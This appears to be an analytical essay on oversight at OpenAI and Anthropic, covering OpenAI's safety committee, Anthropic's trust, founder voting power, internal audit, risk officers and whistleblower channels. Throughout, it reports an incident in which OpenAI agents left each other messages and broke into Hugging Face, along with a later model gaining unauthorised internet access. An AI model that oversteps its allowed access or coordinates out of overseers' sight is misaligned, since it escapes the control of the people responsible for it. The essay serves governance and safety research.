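The earliest public evidence that the SSC knew anything is OpenAI's statement of July 21 (OpenAI, 2026). The company said it was tightening its systems, even though this would slow research somewhat, and was "regularly briefing our Safety and Security Committee on these controls and their impact". OpenAI had linked its agents to the break-in only the day before, so either the briefings had started very recently or the committee was already getting regular updates on security. The briefings, as described, were about the new controls and may not have covered the signals that staff had missed.

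On July 24 a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". Four days later the company said it would go over the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. The technical report, published on August 26, calls the committee's oversight independent and says that the investigation and repairs have been subject to review through OpenAI's established safety processes.

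The committee was involved in the aftermath, and Not For Private Gain agreed that this was appropriate, but it could not establish whether the committee had heard about earlier failures to contain the models. The technical report did not set out to answer that question. OpenAI wrote that the report covered technical lessons and that the company was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined the models' behavior in their own investigation, published the same day.

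Earlier notice might not have prevented the break-in. The SSC's members work part-time, and a specialist on call had judged that the test could continue. Directors would probably have accepted that judgment if they had received nothing else. The late-May observations and the employees' complaint about monitoring would have given them more reason to question it, but no one at OpenAI is known to have had all three pieces of information.

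OpenAI reacted much faster two weeks later, when it had a written threshold to apply. On the night of August 6, it concluded from test results that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced this the next day and paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Everyone was presumably more alert after the Hugging Face incident, but because of the threshold, staff also knew in advance which result mattered and what to do about it. OpenAI had no comparable rule for agents that left each other messages.

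### Who does the committee's work?

The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, reading them all would take one person about 194 hours, or nearly five full-time weeks. No part-time director could do that, so the committee needs someone else to pick out the important ones, and it matters whom that person works for.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit had hired people for grantmaking and general operations but had no chief executive. This fits what Bret Taylor said at Musk's trial, where he described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization. The committee may have staff whom OpenAI hasn't named, and it can borrow people from the PBC, though they would still work for the company. Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September, can interpret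 technical evidence himself, but he has to know it exists.

OpenAI's safety staff has also changed a good deal. The company's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the break-in. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. As Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI preparedness team*, both sides agree that separate senior staff now handle separate risks, and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

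Constantin thought the change meant that no single team had the whole picture any more. Specialists may well understand their own subjects better, and Jain could put their findings together for the SSC, but the committee would then depend heavily on one manager's summary. The Hugging Face incident was partly a failure to combine observations from different groups, so this seems a risky time to divide the work further.

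Around October 1, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI accused all three of mishandling sensitive information and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. Korbak said the company told him orally that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that it had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

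OpenAI has not released enough detail for outsiders to judge who is right. A company is entitled to dismiss people who break its confidentiality rules, but the three wrote in a joint letter that the dismissals had left colleagues afraid to speak up. If that is true, the SSC could lose one of its few potential sources of information outside management. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify restricting METR. In November, however, OpenAI announced that METR and three other organizations would be embedded in the company as assessors.

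### What OpenAI changed, and who hears more as a result

OpenAI made most of its changes between August and November 2026. The table separates changes that give only managers more information from changes that might also give the SSC more.

| Change | What it does | Who learns more |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rules | Specify which model behavior staff must report, who responds and who can stop a run | Staff and managers |
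| Automatic alerts | Page the safety, security and research teams about dangerous behavior | Staff and managers |
| Training pauses | Give staff time to investigate and repair | Mainly management; the SSC was getting briefings on the first restrictions |
| Safety cases | Put the argument that training is safe, and the evidence for it, in writing | Whoever approves the training; the SSC could ask to see them |
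| Public incident reports | Describe what models did and how OpenAI responded | Everyone, once management has investigated |
| Official investigations | Require OpenAI to preserve or hand over documents | State and possibly EU officials |

The escalation rules address the failures of May and June most directly. OpenAI promised in its technical report a protocol that would rank incidents by severity and specify who must respond, including when agents communicate without permission. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. An on-call employee who is unsure would therefore no longer let a test continue. This monitoring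 uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

Neither document describes an alert that goes automatically to the SSC. Notifying directors of every alarm would make little sense, but OpenAI could send them a monthly count, or notify them within a day whenever a model gets onto the internet without permission. Currently, the committee can benefit from the new system only if managers pass on what they learn or a director asks.

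The alerts also work only as long as monitors can follow a model's reasoning. Not For Private Gain mentions a rumor that Astra uses a technique making it smarter and cheaper but harder to monitor. The three dismissed employees denied leaking concerns about this to the press, and urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models closely. If a model's reasoning were unreadable, everyone from the on-call engineer to the SSC's chair would be less well informed.

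OpenAI paused some work at once in July, and in August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards models for success, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and restarted it on August 28. A later pause, described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, is more informative. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. In late May a similar observation had not even reached the leaders of the July 5 response. This time it led the company to stop work, which suggests that information now moves much better inside OpenAI, at least while regulators and journalists are watching. OpenAI has not made clear whether the SSC had any part in the decision.

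Safety cases could help the committee more. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during that pause, said structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company called full safety cases, which set out the evidence and reasoning about a system's risks, an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for them. By November it had begun to use them and required reviews before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. This extends scrutiny to the stage where the July incident began. A safety case also gives directors a document to request and something specific to check, such as whether monitors cover every test. But employees of the PBC write it, so it will contain only what they know and choose to include.

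OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* collects the company's public disclosures since July. Directors can read these disclosures, which makes it harder for managers to give the committee a more favorable account. However, the disclosures come after the fact, and OpenAI chooses what they include.

Government investigators can demand documents that OpenAI would rather keep private. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in late August, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal records, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open a formal investigation as soon as that month, though whether EU rules cover a model that OpenAI used only for research is disputed. These inquiries send information to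 officials rather than to the SSC, but they may be the public's most likely way to find out what the committee heard before July 21, since emails and committee papers would show whether anyone had told it about the events of May, June and early July.

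## What can Anthropic's trust find out, and what can it decide?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trustees can ask the company for information, and Anthropic must warn them before it takes certain major steps. But Anthropic's accounts of the trust don't describe any power for trustees to block a model release themselves. Since the company's stock market listing in November 2026, its founders and employees have apparently been able to overrule the trust by acting together.

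### How the trust got its majority

Anthropic first wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to choose a director until 2023, so in the meantime Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. The committee then became a trust, and Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, mainly to let the trust elect directors.

The trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic phased in this power because it wanted time to correct an untested design and thought that young companies often work best with simple governance. An update to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical 2024 forum post, quoted a report that the last two increases would come in July and November of that year. The board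 has since grown to seven seats.

The LTBT is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of named beneficiaries. Its aim is the same as Anthropic's, so the trustees must make sure the company balances profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. They are not free to put safety above everything else. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must ignore investors' interests when they decide safety and security issues.

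### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a yearlong search. Trustees now choose their own successors, but Morley and colleagues explain that they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Management can therefore argue against a candidate, but the trustees decide. Trustees serve one-year terms so that they regularly judge one another's work.

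Trustees hold no shares in the company and are independent of its management and investors, according to Anthropic (2026). Neither the company's 2023 account nor the lawyers' essay mentions a fee for serving as a trustee.

Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was still serving in October 2026. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Lichtenberg lists three others:

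- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic had announced earlier, was no longer on the list.

Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, was one of the first five trustees. None of the four trustees in October had made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Without that background, the trustees may not notice when a test is missing, which could limit what they learn. However, Bernanke at least has experience of a similar problem, because the Federal Reserve supervises banks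 that know far more about their own risks than it does.

### The directors the trust has elected

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's certificate of incorporation, worked out who had elected each director as of early October. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drugmaker Novartis. The analysis inferred by elimination that the trust had also chosen Chris Liddell, a former Microsoft executive. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Shareholders had elected the other three directors: Yasmin Razavi, an investor, and the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president.

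This left three directors on each side, so the trust did not have a majority during those months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. If all three of the trust's directors had opposed a release and the others had supported it, he would have decided. Razavi might well have voted with the trust's directors, and the trust could have filled the seat. But Anthropic created the trust for rare emergencies, and an emergency may not leave it five months to find a director.

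### One share with 50.1% of the vote

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, confirms that the trust elects a majority of the board. It also reports that a company owned by the founders, which it calls the Founder LLC, received a single Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose.

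| Class of stock | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Matters put to shareholders generally, with at most 49.9% of the vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | The founders' company | The same matters as Class A, with 50.1% of the vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
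| T | The trust | A majority of the directors |

The founders' voting power is much larger than their financial stake. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares into a fund for charitable purposes. Those shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion, so the seven founders together own about 10%. If each gives away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the vote, because the Class F share's power doesn't depend on how many other shares they hold.

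The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the aim of the supervoting power was to help protect the founders from outside shareholders' pressure. This could help the mission, because if Anthropic delayed a lucrative model, angry investors could not vote in three directors who wanted to release it. But the founders include the chief executive and the president, so the arrangement also protects the managers the board is supposed to oversee. Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need a majority of independent directors.

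The founders' control can end, or lapse for a particular vote, in two ways:

- The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the Founder LLC for 90 days.
- If most of the founders can't agree on a vote, the share follows the Class A shareholders. If 60% of Class A votes were in favor, 60% of the founders' votes would be too.

Membership of the Founder LLC therefore matters more than the title of co-founder. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Ben Mann has the title but is not a member. Anthropic commented that "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

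The trust's power has no end date. If the Class F share disappeared, Class A shareholders would elect three directors and the trust would still elect four. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until enough of them have left, and the trust to run it after that.

### What the trustees can find out

Trustees lack a director's right to inspect company records, so their access to information depends on Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, a contract with the company, and the company's policies.

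| What trustees can get | Where it comes from | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of certain major actions | Certificate of incorporation | Binding |
| Information and resources they request | Agreement between the trustees and Anthropic | Binding, with exceptions; text unpublished as of early October 2026 |
| Reports on a model's dangerous capabilities | Anthropic's safety policy | Company policy, which the company can change |
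| Regular briefings, or staff of their own | No published rule | Undisclosed, if they exist |

The notice requirement is the firmest of these, but it is narrow. Actions that require notice include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring most of the company's shares, according to loops. Both examples concern who controls Anthropic and its technology, and neither would cover a failed safety test.

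The right to request information is much broader. Morley and colleagues write that it covers anything "reasonably appropriate" to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse to protect confidential customer information, for example, or if the cost or effort would clearly be unreasonable and far exceed the benefit. These exceptions are sensible, and the results of a safety test would rarely fall under either. The agreement also covers resources, so trustees could presumably ask for an engineer's time or for money to hire an outside expert, but they would have to know what information or help to request.

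Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has at times filled some of that gap. Under the October 2024 version, if managers decided to release a model after a full assessment of its dangerous capabilities, they had to send their decision and the report behind it to the board and the trust before the release, so trustees would have received the evidence without asking. However, the board only had to consult the trust before changing the policy, and Anthropic has since rewritten it. California's law on safety frameworks gives such a promise some legal force until the company changes it.

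The trustees could also learn a lot from the directors they elected, who can demand company records. But those directors also depend on management for information. According to the filing, Daniela Amodei chairs the board, so one of the managers it oversees also leads its meetings. Managers can be selective when they brief directors, and directors can be selective when they brief trustees.

Trustees without staff are therefore at least as dependent on management as directors are. All four trustees have had demanding careers outside AI, and neither of the 2023 accounts mentions employees who work for the trust. The trust does have an administrative trustee, a Delaware institution whose duties are to keep the trust under Delaware's courts and law. Anthropic responds that the trustees have a broad right to its information and resources. That right helps only once someone raises a suspicion, which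 the METR evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to do.

### What the trustees could do about a dangerous model

Suppose a trustee learns that a new model failed a safety test and will go on sale in a week. The trustee could raise it with the chief executive or with the directors the trust elected. If those directors agreed, they could call for a board vote. If they refused, the trustees could remove them and elect others, who would need time to understand the problem before voting. The new directors would have the same duty to balance profit and mission, and might reach the same decision.

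Accounts differ on whether the trust can block decisions directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported shortly before the filing that the trust could block important decisions. In its 2023 account, the company described only a right to notice and said it expected the board to make the important decisions. The trust may have gained a veto since then, or the article may be referring to the trust's ability to block decisions through its directors, which would take longer and might fail.

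It is also unclear whether a release would go to the board at all. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). If managers can release a model without a board vote, the trust's directors would first have to put the release on the agenda, and to do that they would again need to know about it in time.

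This design works better for slow problems than urgent ones. If Anthropic neglected its safety research for a year, trustees could gather evidence, question managers and replace directors. They would have much more trouble stopping a particular release in a particular week, and the extreme events Anthropic designed the trust for could develop within days.

### Can shareholders override the trust?

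The best-known criticism is Zach Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it had not published the trust agreement or said how large a supermajority was required. Stein-Perlman argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

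Anthropic had already explained in 2023 why it wanted this "failsafe". It called the trust an experiment and thought such things were rarely right on the first try, so it wanted a way to correct mistakes. Most changes would need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the shareholders. Once the trust won its board majority, the trustees and the board would no longer be able to make changes without the shareholders. The shareholder majority needed to bypass the trustees would rise as the trust's powers grew. A failsafe is reasonable because the trustees choose their own successors, so a group that performed badly could otherwise keep its power indefinitely. But shareholders would be most tempted to use it when the trust cost them money, even if the trust was doing its job.

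Stein-Perlman also worried about a clause that lets the company, and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, enforce the trust in court. In a follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he wrote that an independent person had told him the clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trust broke its own rules. He found this reassuring but had not verified it. The clause still gives enforcement power to the parties the trust is meant to restrain, and the lawyers' essay mentions no such power for the public.

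The required majorities later became known. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an entry that an AI model checked against the certificate, gives two routes from November 2025. One needed 85% of the voting power, and the other depended on 75% of the voting common stock held by the founders. If the 85% rule had carried over to the current shares, the public could not have reached it alone. The founders would have needed about 70% of the Class A votes, since 50.1% plus 70% of 49.9% is roughly 85%.

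But Anthropic changed the rules before the listing by amending its certificate in September 2026. In the amended certificate, loops found no way for other shareholders to override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. That agreement was still unpublished, as was a separate voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust can elect. Around the same time, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to give employees stock with tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

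The October filing removes most of the original worry about outside investors. Anthropic warned buyers of its Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", and the stock that Amazon and Google hold as partners normally carries no votes. But Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

How much this weakens the trust depends on the employees. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with the chief executive against the board, and many had shares at stake. Anthropic's employees also report to the founders, and they would have a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's could only threaten to resign. But the founders can't overrule the trust without the employees' support. Many employees joined because of the mission, and those who work on safety could judge the trustees' concerns better than any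 outside investor. Their vote might even protect the trust if they had heard the trustees' side.

### Has the trust ever publicly opposed Anthropic?

The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or opposed a management decision. The trustees may have agreed with what Anthropic did. They may also have objected in private and got their way, since they advise the board and the company's leaders, and advisers usually keep their disagreements private. Or they may never have heard about something they would have opposed. Anthropic never expected the trustees to intervene in everyday business, so a few years without a known intervention are not strong evidence for any of these explanations.

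The trustees have one place to speak publicly, a commentary of about two pages at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to repeat every year. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that Anthropic has made significant progress, "but I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The commentary would be a good place for the trustees to say whether Anthropic had ever refused them information, or whether they had asked for a release to be delayed. But Anthropic publishes the report, and trustees who wanted to criticize the company in an emergency could not wait for the next edition.

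Frazier called choosing five people for such consequential work "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He thought the founders' role in selecting the first trustees might have helped preserve the mission, but that it also raised questions about the trustees' independence. That concern is weaker now that four of the five original trustees have left, but it remains because the company still advises on every new appointment.

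### How the trust compares with OpenAI's arrangement

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors | The trust elects four of seven; the founders have 50.1% of the vote on the other three | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them |
| Who must be separate from whom | Trustees must be financially disinterested | The SSC's chair and at least one other Foundation director can't sit on the PBC's board |
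| What overseers must be told | Trustees get notice of certain major actions and can request information | The SSC's chair gets what the PBC's board regularly receives |
| Who can change the rules | The trustees with other shareholders, or apparently the founders and employees without the trustees | OpenAI, with the Foundation's approval for some changes and California's consent to leave its memorandum |

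OpenAI's overseers have more formal power than Anthropic's trustees, including the power to halt a release, but most of them also sit on the company's board. None of Anthropic's four trustees serving in October was also a director, so they can judge the board without assessing their own work, but they miss what people learn by attending its meetings. Among the Danish foundation-owned companies, profits were highest where the overlap between overseers and directors fell between these two extremes.

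Anthropic could narrow this gap by letting trustees observe board meetings without a vote, as Christiano does at OpenAI. Neither of the 2023 accounts of the trust mentions a right to do so. A trustee who attended could follow up on anything that sounded incomplete, but would still hear only what managers told the board.

California's attorney general can also enforce OpenAI's rules. If Anthropic withheld a report, the trustees would first have to find out that it existed, and would then probably have to enforce their agreement themselves.

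## How can directors get information that management does not filter?

Directors can have someone inside the company report to them, hire their own experts, open a channel for employees, or rely on outside evaluators. Managers can obstruct any of these, because they control the computers, the offices and most of the staff's careers. OpenAI did not agree until late 2026 that an outside evaluator's complete findings would go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The agreement gave the committee one of the most direct routes to unfiltered information at either company.

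### How much a second source is worth

Suppose 10% of a developer's new models are unsafe. Management's report passes 70% of the unsafe models, perhaps because the tests are too easy or someone interprets the results generously. An independent test passes only 20% of them. Safe models always pass both. The table shows the results for 1,000 models.

| What the directors see | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is unsafe |
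|---|---|---|---|
| A pass in management's report | 70 | 900 | 70 ÷ 970 = 7.2% |
| A pass in the independent test | 20 | 900 | 20 ÷ 920 = 2.2% |
| Both passes, with unrelated errors | 14 | 900 | 14 ÷ 914 = 1.5% |
| Both passes, with the second based on management's data | 60 | 900 | 60 ÷ 960 = 6.3% |

A pass from management lowers the risk only from 10% to 7.2%, so directors who rely on it learn little. A pass from the independent test lowers it to 2.2%. If the two make unrelated errors, the independent test also passes 20% of the 70 unsafe models that management missed, so 14 unsafe models pass both.

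The last row shows why a second report based on the same data adds less than it seems to. Suppose that in 60 of those 70 models, management's tests never triggered the danger, and in the other 10, the data showed the danger but management explained it away. A careful outsider who reads the same data can catch only the 10. Directors who think the two reports are independent will believe the risk is 1.5% when it is really 6.3%.

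The nonprofit evaluator METR has done both kinds of review at Anthropic. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the company's August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who see only the company's report can find a weak argument, but they are unlikely to notice a test result that the company left out.

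METR had much more non-public data when it reviewed another part of the same report, on the use of AI to speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, but had called a doubling "plausible" in the private version of its report. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them can't show how much the extra data mattered. But a director who had read only the public version would not have known that the speedup might be close to a doubling.

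### Internal audit

Internal audit is a unit inside a company that checks its risk controls and reports to the board, not to management. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes it for AI companies, using the standard Three Lines Model. The first line would be the teams that build and release models, and the second would be the safety and security specialists who advise and challenge them. Internal audit would be the third line. It takes no part in the core work, so it has no project of its own to defend.

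Auditors could check whether the required tests took place, whether monitors were running and whether failures reached the right people, without having to judge whether a model is dangerous. At OpenAI in 2026, an audit of monitoring could have found that the monitors were off during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Schuett also suggests that internal auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers.

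Management can weaken an internal audit unit by underfunding it, answering its questions slowly or influencing the pay of its head. Schuett acknowledges that senior managers can capture internal audit, that it adds friction, and that its value depends on whether auditors can recognize bad practices. Recruiting could be especially hard, because few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, and those who do can probably earn more building models.

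According to Schuett, most listed companies have adopted the Three Lines Model. The New York Stock Exchange requires an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, whose rules apply to Anthropic, does not. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, comes closer to Schuett's proposal. Under the code, developers should make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that the company is managing severe risks properly. It is unclear how far either company has done this.

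Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to better financial performance, stronger controls and less fraud. But well-run companies may simply spend more on auditing, and fraud is a much more familiar problem than a dangerous AI model. Internal oversight failed at the American bank Wells Fargo, which had internal auditors, risk managers and an ethics hotline while its staff opened accounts customers had not requested. According to a 2017 report by the bank's independent directors, the board learned only from public settlements in 2016 that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over such practices. The auditors had checked individual controls without asking what was causing the misconduct.

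### A risk officer whom only the board can remove

A chief risk officer follows a company's risks daily and can warn the board about a problem before a decision, whereas auditors often arrive afterwards. But a chief executive who can dismiss the risk officer can easily discourage bad news. One remedy is to let only the board appoint or remove the officer. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, recommends that the board or its risk committee approve any dismissal and that the bank disclose it publicly.

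Even a risk officer with that protection needs managers to cooperate. They can leave the officer out of meetings or send data late, and an officer who works with the same executives every day may come to share their views. The board also has to notice when the officer stops raising concerns.

Banks provide the best evidence. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored American bank holding companies on how strong and independent their risk management was. Those with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and were less exposed to rare, very large losses. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board did better in the crisis than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. Cautious banks may have been more likely to give their risk officers power in the first place, so the reporting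 line may not explain the whole difference. Still, these studies are more relevant to AI safety than studies of average profits, because they cover a rare disaster.

The British bank HBOS illustrates the danger the rule is meant to prevent. Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, lost his job in 2004 after warning, by his account, that the bank was growing too fast. The bank needed a rescue in 2008. HBOS said that an investigation by the accounting firm KPMG had found no merit in Moore's claims.

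Anthropic's safety policy created a similar post, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Its first two holders, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were co-founders, so they had the standing to be heard, but they were also part of the management that such an officer is supposed to check.

### Staff, lawyers and money for the directors

A board can also hire its own staff. A small office might have two engineers who can interpret test results, a security specialist and a lawyer, whose jobs all depend on the directors. They could review the records that Delaware law lets directors inspect and explain which results the directors should ask about.

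Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the audit committee of a listed company can hire independent lawyers and other advisers, and the company must provide the funding the committee considers appropriate. Management therefore can't block an investigation of the accounts by refusing to pay for it. Anthropic became subject to this rule when it listed its shares. But the rule covers only the audit committee's own duties, which mainly concern the accounts, and a safety committee has no equivalent legal right.

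The OpenAI Foundation could pay for staff to support its directors instead of borrowing the PBC's staff, since it does not need the PBC's permission to hire an engineer. But the engineer would still need the PBC's cooperation to see internal systems. Without that access, the directors' staff would mostly read the documents management gave them.

The staff can also become a filter. If five people summarize everything for the directors, they will leave things out, and they may develop grudges or favorites. Directors are better off if they also hear from management and sometimes look at the underlying evidence. Boards often hire their own lawyers only after a scandal. OpenAI's board engaged WilmerHale in December 2023, when the lawyers could explain what had gone wrong but it was too late to prevent it.

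### Private meetings and board observers

Directors can meet employees without their managers at almost no cost. An engineer may tell a director that staff had only four days to run a test, or that colleagues have stopped raising a particular concern. Management can undermine these meetings by choosing who attends or by asking employees afterwards what they said. To protect employees, directors can choose them at random and hold the meetings on a fixed schedule, so that an invitation doesn't suggest anyone has complained.

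Meetings with randomly chosen employees can easily miss a problem that few people know about. Suppose five of 200 technical employees know of a serious failure, and directors meet ten at random each quarter. The chance that they meet at least one of the five is about 23% in one quarter and nearly two-thirds over a year. That person must also decide to mention the failure. Such meetings are therefore better suited to slow problems, such as a culture of rushed testing, than to an emergency that develops within weeks.

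The New York Stock Exchange requires audit committees to meet separately with management, the internal auditors and the outside auditors. The rule does not cover meetings with ordinary employees, but it makes private conversations routine. OpenAI's directors had no such routine in 2023, and their secret talks with two executives became part of a crisis.

A board observer attends meetings without a vote and can tell whoever they represent what the directors discussed and how management answered. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board for some months after the 2023 crisis and gave up the seat in July 2024. Paul Christiano and Zico Kolter can now attend the PBC's board meetings on the OpenAI Foundation's behalf.

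A board observer hears the same filtered account as everybody else in the room. Companies commonly ask observers to leave when the board gets legal advice, which may be when it discusses the worst news. An observer might learn more in meetings below board level. If a member of the Safety and Security Committee's staff attended meetings of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the committee would hear the arguments before anyone condensed them into a recommendation on safeguards.

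### Whistleblower channels

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have an internal channel for anonymous reports. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused.

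This gives directors a legal right to hear bad news they didn't ask for, which Delaware law does not. But the right has several gaps:

- It covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary software engineer who notices something strange may fall outside it.
- A catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Agents leaving each other messages would probably not have seemed that serious.
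- A quarterly report may come too late. At OpenAI, only about six weeks separated the first observation of the message board from the break-in at Hugging Face.
- The reports go to the developer's own directors, so Anthropic's trustees would not automatically get them. At OpenAI, Kolter should see them as the SSC's chair, because he is entitled to safety information that goes to the PBC's board.

SB 53 also forbids developers from punishing covered employees who report such dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone at the company with authority to address them. The law's list of recipients does not mention outside evaluators or the press.

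Company policies can go further. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, reports that OpenAI's policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns, such as violations of its Preparedness Framework and gaps in testing. Experts and senior leaders review these concerns, which may go to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), though the company apparently decides which ones do. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy let staff report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to tell the board regularly about serious cases that the company had confirmed. Reports about the officer could go to a director, but other reports went to management first.

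Formal protection is of little use if people are afraid to use it. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, addressed a complaint about their dismissals directly to the SSC and two other bodies. It argued that safety staff see risks first, and that after the dismissals everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". Whoever is right about the dismissals, a safety committee shouldn't have to learn about the staff's fears from former employees.

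Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report AI security weaknesses or dangers, including internally, and employers could not make them waive this protection. The bill was still in committee at the end of 2025, and Congress does not appear to have passed it since. It would not require companies to pass these reports on to directors.

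Research on corporate fraud suggests that employees are an important source of unfiltered information. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the financial regulator 7%. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that companies whose staff used internal reporting systems more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements, so directors might worry more when a hotline receives few reports than when it receives many.

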